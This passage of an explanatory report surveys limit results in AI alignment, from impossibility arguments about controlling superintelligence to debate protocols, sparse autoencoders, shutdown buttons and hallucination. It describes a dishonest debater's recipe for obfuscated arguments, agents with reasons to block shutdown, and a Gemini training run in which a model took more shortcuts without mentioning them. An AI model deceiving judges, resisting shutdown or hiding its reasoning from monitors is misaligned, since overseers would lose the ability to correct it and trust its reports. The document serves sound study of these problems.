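That was roughly how forum readers responded to von Wendt and Ellen's summary. One commenter agreed that controlling a superintelligence would be very hard, but said the arguments didn't prove it was impossible. The commenter thought they relied on unusual definitions, treated two extreme kinds of control poorly and dismissed everything in between, and wanted the authors to weaken their conclusions to match their support. This objection is fair, and it doesn't depend on whether Yampolskiy offered an alternative.

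In the comments, one of the summary's authors shared feedback from the AI safety researcher Linda Linsefors. She thought the summary highlighted some of the paper's weakest parts and undersold the most important ones, such as the survey of results from other fields. She also thought it spent too long telling LessWrong readers why AI safety mattered, which they already knew. She expected the summary to make people less interested in Yampolskiy's work, and was not surprised that a comment had received more upvotes than the post. Some of the cool reception may therefore have been a response to how the summary presented the paper, and readers who stopped at the paradox could have missed sounder results.

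### The argument from evolution

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, has a different argument, which Ellen explained to forum readers. It concerns machinery that can maintain itself and make its own replacement parts without human help. Landry and Ellen call their conclusion "substrate-needs convergence", and reach it roughly as follows:

1. Parts wear out, so the machinery must keep replacing them. It also keeps learning new code, and its copies are never perfect, so its parts vary.
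2. Some variants happen to change their surroundings in ways that help them last or multiply. These become more common, whether or not any AI intends it.
3. Machines and people need different surroundings. Making computer chips takes extreme heat and toxic chemicals, and machines can do without the air and water that people need.
4. A control system can sense, model and correct only a few of the machinery's effects on the world, while natural selection acts on all of them.
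5. Selection therefore eventually defeats any control system, and the machinery makes the Earth uninhabitable for people.

Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years. The first three steps describe a plausible pressure that most discussions of an AI's goals leave out. The fourth step is also true, but the fifth doesn't follow from it, because a control system doesn't have to track every effect to prevent a particular one. Dam operators can keep a reservoir from overflowing without following each drop of water. Cancer is a closer analogy, because selection among dividing cells favours it. Most bodies suppress it for decades but not permanently, which gives some support to Landry and Ellen's worry about the long run.

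Landry and Ellen's conclusion that extinction becomes certain also depends on an assumption about how the risk changes over time. If the chance of disaster is 1 per cent in the first century and halves every century after that, the total risk never reaches 2 per cent. They would have to show that the risk cannot keep falling in this way.

One commenter questioned Ellen about this at length. The commenter asked why designers couldn't give an AI an instinct against pollution, since people can toilet-train a child, and why a society of AIs couldn't keep up a similar restraint, since most Hindus in India have refused to eat cows for thousands of years. The commenter also suggested many safeguards that would all have to fail at once. The commenter thought Ellen had at best shown that the problem was unsolvable in practice, and that someone who wanted to ban AI would do better to argue that building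 it was unwise than that safety was logically impossible.

Ellen replied that practical unsolvability would also justify restricting AI companies. He rejected the comparisons because children depend on their parents, and cows need much the same environment as people. He said redundant safeguards work in aircraft because engineers know what has to be kept safe, whereas self-modifying machinery would keep changing in ways the safeguards were not designed for. He also complained that readers were not following his premises, and compared them to colleagues who replace a mathematician's axioms with their own and then announce that the proof fails. After dozens of similar conversations, he declined to answer any more quick counterexamples.

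It is reasonable to ask critics which premise they reject, but a counterexample is also a proper reply to a claim about all possible systems, and it helps to identify the premise on which the conclusion depends. Ellen had also left the formal reasoning out of his post to keep it short, so readers had to judge a claim of logical necessity from an outline. Another reader of the exchange told him that the failure of all control seemed "more asserted than proven". In response, he restated the fourth step and asked critics to show that evolutionary forces are simple enough for a machine to model.

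Despite the hostility in the thread, one reader strongly agreed that more people should study whether the control problem has a solution, and thought that a firm negative answer would change the whole field.

### Two preprints against whole research programmes

In 2025 Jasper Yao published two preprints with even broader conclusions. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) starts from a supposed paradox. We use machine learning because we can't list all the rules for behaving well, but to teach a machine those rules we would need examples covering every case, which would require the list. This would be a contradiction if learners needed to see every case. They don't, because machine learning is meant to generalise from some cases to others. Generalisation can fail, and we have to measure how often it does.

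Yao adds five "pillars of impossibility" and claims that each is enough on its own to show that alignment is impossible. One is that the set of safe policies has measure zero, so that someone who chose a network's settings at random would have no chance of finding a safe one. The proof sketch relies on the boundary between safe and unsafe networks, which can have zero volume even if the set of safe networks does not, just as a country has area although its border has none. A network that always responds by doing nothing will usually go on doing nothing after a tiny change to its settings, so unless inaction counts as harm, there is a region of safe networks around it. In Yao's own experiment, a small but nonzero fraction of random policies, 186 of 50,000 (0.372 per cent), fell below the chosen threshold for danger.

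Another pillar has a better proof. Yao shows that checking whether a policy is safe on every input is coNP-complete, so no fast method works for all policies unless P equals NP. His proof turns any logical formula into a policy that acts safely on exactly the inputs that make the formula true. The policy is safe on every input only if the formula is always true, and checking that is a well-known hard problem.

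He anticipates the objection that this is only a worst case, and replies that the worst case is what matters because an advanced AI would search for the rare inputs on which its safeguards fail. That is a good reason to want safety on the worst input, but the theorem is about a different worst case, the worst policy that anyone might ask us to check. Developers have some choice over which policies they build. They could favour designs that are easier to check, as chip makers do, though nobody yet knows whether a very capable AI could have such a design.

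Yao's preprint ends with three options: limit what AI can do, accept risks that nobody can verify, or invent systems that are safe by construction. If the third is possible, alignment is not a logical contradiction.

In the second preprint, *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, Yao (2025) claims to eliminate "entire research programs". These include interpretability, which studies how AI systems work inside; debate, in which AI systems argue before a judge; and Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles. Yao argues that each needs a universal approximator, a type of network that can imitate any continuous function if it is large enough, and that any useful one must be full of "catastrophes", so none of these methods can be safe.

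A catastrophe here is a point where a tiny change in the input causes a large change in the output. That can be dangerous, but it is not a disaster in itself. A spam filter has such a point wherever a message is borderline. The argument also relies on what a type of network can represent, which does not show what a particular network does. The same type that can imitate a wildly unstable function can also imitate a constant one.

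Yao's argument also has a mathematical problem. Yao cites Hassler Whitney's theorem on smooth functions to show that catastrophes are dense, meaning that every point has one arbitrarily close to it. But for typical smooth maps from one plane to another, Whitney found only folds, which lie along curves, and cusps, which are isolated points, so most of the plane is free of both. The argument therefore doesn't establish that the research programmes Yao lists have serious limits, though they may.

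### Yampolskiy's reply to the sceptics

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) catalogued the reasons people give for dismissing the dangers of AI, and included scepticism about research on impossibility results. Sceptics say that theoretical limits may cause little trouble in practice. He also mentions the fear that such work will reduce funding for AI safety or deter new researchers. He replies that this is no argument against the importance of research on AI risk in general, which is true but answers neither complaint. Answering the first requires evidence, case by case, that a limit applies to systems people might build.

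He also considers people who accept the impossibility results and conclude that safety research is wasted effort. Here he says that whether the control problem can be solved is an open question, although he had claimed to settle it the year before, and that not trying is the first step towards failure.

Yampolskiy's more considered view is that limits are a reason to do more safety work. Gödel's incompleteness theorems showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved, and mathematicians kept working. Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientist Richard Lipton, who treats a proof that one class of methods fails as a reason to look carefully outside that class. This is close to Dardashti's advice about no-go theorems. Yampolskiy follows it to some extent by suggesting that developers build collections of powerful but narrow systems, which might be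 easier to control than a single general one. He also used the forum summary to recruit two or three researchers to work out which known theorems apply to AI. This may be the summary's most useful result, since most of these arguments don't show that the theorems they cite apply to AI systems.

### Bans and lawsuits

Outside the field, these writers have used their conclusions to argue for restrictions. Yampolskiy wants governments to consider limited moratoriums and partial bans on some kinds of AI. Ellen thinks AI development has to be restricted, and told forum readers that he was working on lawsuits and lobbying with artists, environmentalists and military veterans. Christiano expected a real proof of impossibility to make it easier for developers to agree not to build dangerous systems, since nobody wants an AI that turns against them.

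On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups asked a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the groups cite documented cyberattacks and other harmful actions by AI systems, as well as the companies' own statements that their technology might one day destroy humanity. Public Citizen, one of the groups, emphasises bioweapons and cyberattacks in its announcement, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint relies on California's unfair competition law and lists the development of superintelligence among the allegedly unlawful practices.

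The groups allege that the companies cannot prevent their AI systems from causing catastrophic harm. This resembles Yampolskiy's thesis, but it concerns what particular companies can do now. A judge could accept it on the evidence of past incidents without deciding whether anyone could ever build a safe superintelligence.

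## Which narrower limit results changed what alignment researchers do?

Sweeping claims that nobody can control AI have changed little in alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Some narrower results have changed more, because they concern methods researchers were already using or planning to use. Researchers turned to new assumptions and protocols after a theorem about learning people's preferences and an experiment with debates. One large team cut back its work on a popular way of reading a model's internal activity. Results about shutdown buttons and about AI models inventing facts have so far had less effect on how companies build AI systems.

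### Inferring what people want from what they do

Nobody can write down everything people value, so some researchers hoped a machine could learn those values by watching people. The usual method, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward function (a score for each action in each situation) that explains a person's behaviour. It normally assumes that people choose the best action, or at least make only random mistakes. But people also make systematic mistakes, such as underestimating how long a job will take. Researchers hoped that with enough data a machine could learn someone's preferences and biases together.

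Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. Suppose Ann always picks tea over coffee. Here are two explanations:

- Tea is worth 1 to her and coffee 0, and she picks whatever is worth most.
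- Tea is worth 0 to her and coffee 1, and she picks whatever is worth least.

Both explanations predict that Ann will choose tea every time. Watching her in other situations doesn't help, because reversing the rewards and the planner together never changes the behaviour. Any reward function fits any behaviour if the planner ignores the rewards and just lists what the person does. An AI that relied on such evidence could go badly wrong. Regret is the value lost by not acting in the best way, and whatever the AI did, some reward function that fits the evidence would make its regret at least half the largest possible.

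The proof takes one line, and Paul Christiano had made a similar point in 2015. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution was to show that the usual remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't work. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Reversing Ann's rewards and planner adds only a couple of minus signs, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original.

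They also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than absurd ones such as the bare list. One of their arguments is that a reasonable explanation has to specify the size of every bias. One critic objected on LessWrong that the same arguments would imply that physicists can't find the laws of nature by preferring simple theories, since a list of everything that happens could replace the laws. This is a good objection to the conjecture, but a much weaker one to the point about reversal. Two physical theories that always predict the same events are usually equally useful, whereas an AI that had learned the reversed version of Ann would bring her coffee.

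The solution is to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Nobody can derive these from observation alone, but people must already share some of them, because they often agree about who is being irrational. Examining how a person makes decisions might also help. For example, if Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet, she may want his money and be relying on her cards. Or she may want to charm him by losing, and have concluded from his confident manner that he has the better hand. If we could read her decision procedure, we could see whether it makes her call when she will probably win or when she will probably lose. But we would first have to know which part of the procedure represented winning.

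In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) added assumptions to get round the theorem. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and either that the person is close to optimal or that the machine already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. They tested this on simulated people moving around a grid who were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. Learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network that had to imitate the person's planning was so inaccurate that its errors usually outweighed the benefit. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, machines would need some built-in knowledge of human biases.

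Later researchers mostly asked how wrong the assumptions can be before the method fails. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) gives mild conditions under which the error in the inferred rewards is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies exactly which errors several common models tolerate, and accepts that some ambiguity will always remain except perhaps in very narrow domains. Others found reasons for optimism. According to *Human irrationality* (2021), biases provide extra information if the machine models them correctly. Someone who walks the long way home to avoid a cake shop suggests by doing so that cake tempts her and that she is trying not to eat it. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that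 people's values are connected, so a machine could infer many of them from a few.

The theorem also became part of the case against a more ambitious plan, in which an AI would learn a complete account of what humans care about and then maximise it. Rohin Shah opened a series of forum posts on this plan with *What is ambitious value learning?*, where he called it difficult and "probably not what we should be aiming for". Armstrong described his result in a later post in the series.

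Everyday training changed much less. Companies that train language models on people's choices between two answers still commonly assume raters choose the better answer, apart from random mistakes. This is consistent with the theorem because it is a normative assumption, though a crude one.

### Debates that neither side can settle

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems should debate a question in front of a human judge. The debaters would narrow their disagreement to one small point that the judge could check. They proved that, with perfect play, a judge limited to quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. The proof assumed the debaters had unlimited computing power.

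In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests of debate with human debaters and judges, mainly on physics questions. They fixed several problems, for example by adding a form of cross-examination to catch debaters who changed the meaning of a word halfway through. But they had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, where a dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a fatal mistake that neither side could find.

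They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has managed to factor, although quick tests show that it isn't prime. The dishonest debater argues that it has no prime factors because there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false, but can't tell which without finding a factor. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the honest debater's proof must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge sees two long arguments in which almost every step that anyone checks is correct.

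Barnes and Christiano admit that a judge could learn to distrust this particular trick, but the physics arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones. They also describe a general recipe. The dishonest debater picks a relevant claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues that the claim supports the answer, and repeats. After many rounds, either the answer is right or the debater has collected enough false premises to defend almost anything.

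Irving and others had warned years earlier that debate might fail when perfect play requires too much computation. The experiments added evidence that ordinary debaters often run into this problem, so researchers could no longer treat it as a technicality in the proof. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate might establish only conclusions whose supporting arguments are short enough to check or still hold despite a few mistakes. They suggested turning next to theory or machine-learning experiments instead of more debates between people.

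Theorists took up the problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) described protocols in which an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computing. But debaters had to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge, which gives up much of the advantage of zooming in on one point. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) then announced a protocol that still lets debaters zoom in.

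*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate between Alice, the prover, and Bob, the estimator. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true, without having to find the false one. Alice then picks one and bets that Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She gains in proportion to his error if she has the direction right, and loses if she has it wrong. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach a question that a person can judge.

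Suppose Alice, debating Bob, makes ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither of them knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true. If Alice picks one and bets that his estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so she breaks even on average. Bob knows that one claim must be false, so he can reject the conclusion that depends on all ten.

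Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if Alice is dishonest, Bob can limit her average winnings with not much more computing power than she has. If she is honest, she can win against any Bob, but only under two assumptions. She must be able to answer every smaller question correctly, and her argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims change the conclusion only slightly. They measure stability with a number, ρ, the largest factor by which an argument can multiply such changes.

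An argument from the majority of scientific studies is fairly stable. If two-thirds of the studies show that a drug works, ρ is 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. A chain of ten steps that must all be right has a ρ of 10, since a 1 per cent chance of error in each step can add up to a 10 per cent chance of error in the whole. If the argument has d levels of smaller claims, the protocol guarantees an honest Alice a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). With three levels, that is 1/256 for the drug argument and 1/10,000 for the chain. The computing power Bob needs to detect this margin grows with the inverse square of the margin, so, other things being equal, he needs about 1,500 times as much for the chain.

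The protocol deals with obfuscated arguments by rejecting unstable arguments, including honest ones. This is a safe way to fail, but it gives up part of the original goal. In a comment on the announcement, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The hard cases she and Christiano had described included long, fragile honest arguments, which the protocol still rejects. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and in a July 2026 revision they corrected an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

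The practical evidence is weaker still. Irving agreed with Barnes that the protocol needed experiments, and thought most studies since 2020 had been too small or too shallow to detect obfuscation. Researchers who tried training language models with the protocol on difficult reading questions failed. They argued that larger models alone would not fix this, because the guarantees concern ideal play and ordinary training doesn't necessarily produce it.

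Even so, the 2020 finding has shaped the research agenda. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, sets out what someone would have to show before relying on debate to train a safe system. One requirement is a protocol that avoids obfuscated arguments. The institute has also asked researchers for versions of the new protocol that can cope with systematic human error. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a simpler protocol for the same stable problems and points out that the earlier guarantees hold only on average. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theorists should pay more attention to learning, because checking answers is of limited use if training doesn't produce a model that gives the right ones.

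### Sparse autoencoders and written reasoning at Google

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers that are hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates each list as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each item, called a latent, stands for a concept a person would recognise. By 2025 sparse autoencoders were one of the most popular methods in interpretability, but nobody had a list of a model's true concepts to check the dictionary against.

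Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, therefore tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task in 2025. The task was to detect harmful requests to a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 model, including requests disguised by "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. They compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers. They trained the detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources, with different jailbreaks. The team expected sparse autoencoders to do well there, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts seemed less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

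The results were the opposite. Each detector's score is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training examples and over 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single latent detected harmful requests well. A combination of about 20 latents fitted the training data but did noticeably worse than the probe on the unfamiliar examples. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

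Part of the problem was that the autoencoders lost useful information. Training a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activations, rather than on the original activations, lowered the probe's score by less than 0.001 on the training examples but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

The autoencoders did help in one way. One latent responded to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions. A detector could have scored well by looking for question marks, so the team cleaned the data. The linear probe also benefited from the cleaning, which made the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoders.

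The team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and said it would explore other work, such as comparing different versions of a model and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. It also speculated that the field had invested too much in the method. This is unusually direct evidence of a limit result's influence, because the people who changed course explained why at the time. They added that their own experiment would not have been enough to change their priorities without similar results from other groups.

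In their February 2025 preprint, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found that simple methods could match most of the apparent advantages of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They also remarked on how few negative results anyone had published. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they recalled that promising results kept disappearing when they looked harder for a good simple method to compare them with. "We really wanted SAEs to win!" they wrote, but they came to see a careful negative result as a contribution too.

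The best reply came from Peng, Movva and colleagues in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, a position paper at a 2026 machine-learning conference. They accept that sparse autoencoders may be worse at detecting a concept researchers already have in mind, but argue that the autoencoders are especially good at finding concepts nobody thought to look for. The question marks are a small example of this. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so someone has to decide in advance what it should detect.

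That defence doesn't require a complete or accurate dictionary, and the method may not produce one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested it on artificial data whose true features were known. In the conference version, three of the four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, even though they reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct a model's activity fairly well without finding its real parts.

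Google DeepMind continued some work on sparse autoencoders. In December 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, a large collection of them and related tools for other researchers. By late 2026, researchers were still using sparse autoencoders to explore models and data, but hope that the method would soon make models transparent had weakened considerably.

Google's October 2026 report *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

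### Shutdown buttons

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives three requirements for an AI system with a shutdown button: people can safely turn the system off, the system neither blocks nor forces the use of the button, and it otherwise pursues its goals effectively.

In their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, Nate Soares and three colleagues looked for a utility function that would meet similar requirements. An agent that values staying on more than being switched off has a reason to keep people from pressing its shutdown button, while one with the opposite preference has a reason to get it pressed. One proposal was to add a correction that makes the two outcomes equal in value. But an agent that doesn't care whether anyone presses the button has no reason to keep it working, or to make sure that any machines it builds will respond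 to the button. None of the proposals they examined met all the requirements.

This left open whether a cleverer utility function might work. In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley published proofs of more general results. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains, he considers an agent that can press the shutdown button, prevent anyone from pressing it, or leave it alone. He shows from six assumptions that the agent will act on its preferences between the likely outcomes. The assumptions include that its preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available, and that it plans by reasoning backwards from the end. The agent will therefore prevent shutdown if it thinks it can do more good by staying on, and cause shutdown if it thinks the opposite.

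Thornley proposed giving up completeness, the assumption that for any two options an agent either prefers one or values them equally. Suppose a letter-sorting machine is indifferent between sorting 100 letters before being switched off and sorting 100 letters in a longer run. If it prefers sorting 101 letters to sorting 100, consistency requires it to prefer the longer run with 101 letters to shutdown after 100, so one extra letter gives it a reason to block the shutdown button. With incomplete preferences, the machine can prefer more letters to fewer whenever the runs are equally long, but have no preference between runs of different lengths, even if one includes an extra letter. People sometimes have preferences like this too. Someone who can't choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician usually still can't choose if the law firm offers another 100 pounds a year.

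In 2024 Thornley and several colleagues trained simple agents in small grid worlds to behave roughly this way. They reduced an agent's reward if it kept choosing runs of the same length. The agents learned to pursue their goals effectively within each length and to choose between lengths more or less at random.

The negative results moved theorists from searching for a better utility function to questioning whether an agent should have complete preferences. They have had little visible effect on the systems people use, and no major developer is publicly known to train its main models to have incomplete preferences. Developers of language models don't usually start by writing a utility function for the whole system, and it is unclear how closely such models fit Thornley's assumptions. If a model's preferences are already incomplete or inconsistent, his theorems don't show either that it will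 resist shutdown or that it is safe.

### Invented facts

Language models sometimes "hallucinate", or state plausible falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that under certain conditions a good predictor of text must do this at or above a minimum rate. The main condition is calibration, which means roughly that statements the model gives a certain probability turn up about that often. Training on text pushes a model towards calibration, because if it is systematically too confident, scaling down its probabilities improves its predictions.

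Suppose the training text states many people's birthdays, and a fifth of those facts appear only once. A statistical method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good uses the share of items seen once to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. Here it implies that about 20 per cent of the birthdays in further text would be new to the model. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20 per cent of its probability to unseen birthdays. It can't work out the right dates, and each person has hundreds of wrong ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. When the model writes about birthdays, it will invent roughly one in five. The argument doesn't apply to facts that appear often, such as the birthdays of famous people, or to facts the model can work out from a rule.

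The title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* was easy to over-read, since many readers would skip "calibrated". Kalai and Vempala returned to the subject with two colleagues in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which cites several writers who had called hallucination inevitable and replies that it is inevitable only for base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training. A system could avoid inventing facts by answering questions from a reliable list and saying "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be a poorly calibrated model of ordinary text, but that wouldn't matter to a user who wants to know someone's birthday.

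The 2025 paper also argues that the problem persists after further training in large part because of how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses will score better than one that admits ignorance. The paper recommends that tests state how confident a model should be before it answers, and set the penalty for mistakes to match. If the threshold is t, the penalty for a wrong answer should be t/(1−t) points. For a threshold of 75 per cent the penalty is three points, so a model that is 80 per cent sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. A model that is 60 per cent sure loses 0.6 points on average by answering, so it does better to say that it doesn't know.

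This advice is sensible because of how tests reward guessing, and it would be just as sensible if the 2023 theorem were false. The idea was also not new, since some school exams have long deducted marks for wrong answers, and OpenAI's SimpleQA test, released in 2024, already counted wrong answers separately from questions a model declined to answer. Even if more tests now penalise guessing, that alone would not show that the theorem was the reason.

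## Do limit results need a constructive follow-up to change practice?

Some limit results in alignment changed research plans within months, while others have had almost no effect on what companies build. Perhaps people act on a limit result only when someone offers an alternative. Two older computer science results help test this. Both ruled out something people badly wanted, and researchers then spent decades working on what remained possible. The US census adopted methods from one line of work, but the other still has no practical use.

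### Privacy and the danger of accurate answers

Statistical agencies want to publish facts about groups without revealing facts about anyone in them. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim studied a simple version of this problem. A database holds one secret bit for each of n people, for example 1 if the person has a certain disease and 0 if not. Anyone may choose a group and ask how many of its members have a 1, and the database adds error to each answer to protect people's privacy.

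Suppose the database reports how many people in every possible group have a bit of 1, and no answer is off by more than E. An attacker looks for any list of bits, one per person, that fits all the answers to within E. Such a list exists, because the true one fits. Some people may have a 1 on the attacker's list but a true bit of 0. The true count for this group is 0, and the attacker's count is the size of the group. Both are within E of the same answer, so the group has at most 2E members. The same reasoning applies to people with a false 0, so the attacker is wrong about at most 4E people. With 1,000 people and errors of up to 10, the attacker is right about at least 960 of them.

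That attack needs 2^1000 answers. Dinur and Nissim's main result was that if the errors are much smaller than √n, an ordinary computer can find the list from answers about a manageable number of random groups. The threshold is √n because a list with many wrong bits gives a count for a typical random group that is off by about √n, and smaller errors cannot hide that difference. For a million people, √n is 1,000, so errors of a few dozen give almost no protection.

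The same paper showed that errors of roughly √n can be enough, and that smaller ones suffice if the attacker can ask only a few questions. In 2006 Nissim, Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry and Adam Smith defined differential privacy, which *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* describes as a direct result of the 2003 discovery. A publishing method M is differentially private if

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

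for every set S of possible outputs and every two databases x and x′ that differ in one person's data. The number ε limits how much anyone can learn from the output about that person's data. One person can change a count by at most 1, so an agency can meet the definition by adding random noise whose probability falls by a factor of e^ε with each step away from zero. If ε is 0.1, the noise averages about 10 in size, and one person's data can make no output more than about 10.5 per cent likelier. The values of ε for separate answers add up, so an agency has to share out a fixed budget among the tables it wants to publish.

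American law forbids the Census Bureau to publish data that identify anyone. The Bureau's researchers used its own 2010 tables to reconstruct records of location, sex, age, race and ethnicity that exactly matched 46 per cent of the population. By linking these to commercial data, they correctly identified about 17 per cent of the population. The Bureau then used differential privacy for the 2020 census. Under a slightly looser version of the definition, it set a total ε of 17.14 for the main data on people because it needed tables accurate enough for drawing electoral districts. Since e^17.14 is about 28 million, the guarantee is very weak in the worst case, although the protection against realistic attacks may be much better.

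Alabama sued to stop the Bureau's change, but a federal court refused to block it. The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper argued that guesswork could explain many of the matches, since guessing a common combination of age and sex will often match someone on the block. This is a fair objection to the experiment, but it does not affect the theorem.

Some companies looked for a less demanding defence. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* describes an attack on Diffix, a commercial system that added more noise for each condition in a question. Listing 500 customers one by one takes 500 conditions, which produces too much noise for the attack to work. The attackers instead used a few arithmetic conditions on customer numbers to select groups that were close to random.

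### Program obfuscation

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it works as before but nobody can understand it. A company with a good obfuscator could give out software containing a secret key without anyone being able to extract the key. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010, the full version of a 2001 paper) calls the strongest form of this goal a "virtual black box", meaning that an efficient attacker who has the code should learn only what they could learn by running the program on inputs of their choice. The paper proves that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program.

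The proof uses two programs, C and D, that share two long random passwords, a and b. C outputs b if its input is a, and 0 otherwise. D takes another program as its input, runs it on a, and outputs 1 if the result is b. Someone who can only submit inputs will practically never guess a, so they cannot tell C from a program that always outputs 0. But someone with C's code can feed it to D, which outputs 1. This works even if the code is scrambled, because the scrambled program must still give the same outputs as C. The full proof combines C and D into a single program.

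Barak and his co-authors also defined a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart. For example, one program might calculate (x+1)² and the other x² + 2x + 1. With unlimited computing time, you could meet this goal by replacing each program with the alphabetically first one of its size that does the same thing. So the goal was not impossible in principle, but nobody had an efficient method or a clear idea of what it would be useful for. In 2007 Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum partly explained its usefulness by showing that an efficient method would hide at least as much as any other obfuscation of the same size.

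Sanjam Garg and five colleagues published the first candidate construction of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) in 2013, twelve years after the impossibility result. Vitalik Buterin, in *Obfuscation* (2026), describes the search as a twenty-year project with many failed attempts, and cryptanalysts broke several of the early candidates. According to Quanta Magazine (2020), when the graduate student Aayush Jain gave a talk on iO in 2018, a listener told him, "But I thought iO doesn't exist?" The listener may have read too much into the 2001 theorem or been thinking of the broken candidates. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020), Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai gave a construction based on better-studied assumptions. Sahai also co-wrote the 2001 and 2013 papers.

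Practitioners still can't use any of these obfuscation constructions. Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation (Part II)*, says the mainstream ones would take longer to run than the lifetime of the universe. He also describes a newer design that is much faster but still infeasible, and depends on less tested assumptions.

### The assumptions behind obfuscation after October 2026

No new algorithm can undermine the 2001 impossibility theorem. The proof needs one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, but an obfuscator of the strong kind would itself provide them. The 2020 construction, by contrast, is a conditional result. It needs four tasks to be hard:

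- Learning with errors (LWE): recovering a secret from many linear equations that each contain a small error.
- Learning parity with noise (LPN): the same, except that most of the equations are exact and a few are badly wrong.
- Local generators: telling a truly random string from one that a program has stretched out of a short random seed, when each output bit depends on only a few seed bits.
- SXDH: a problem about elliptic curves that is easy for anyone who can compute discrete logarithms on them.

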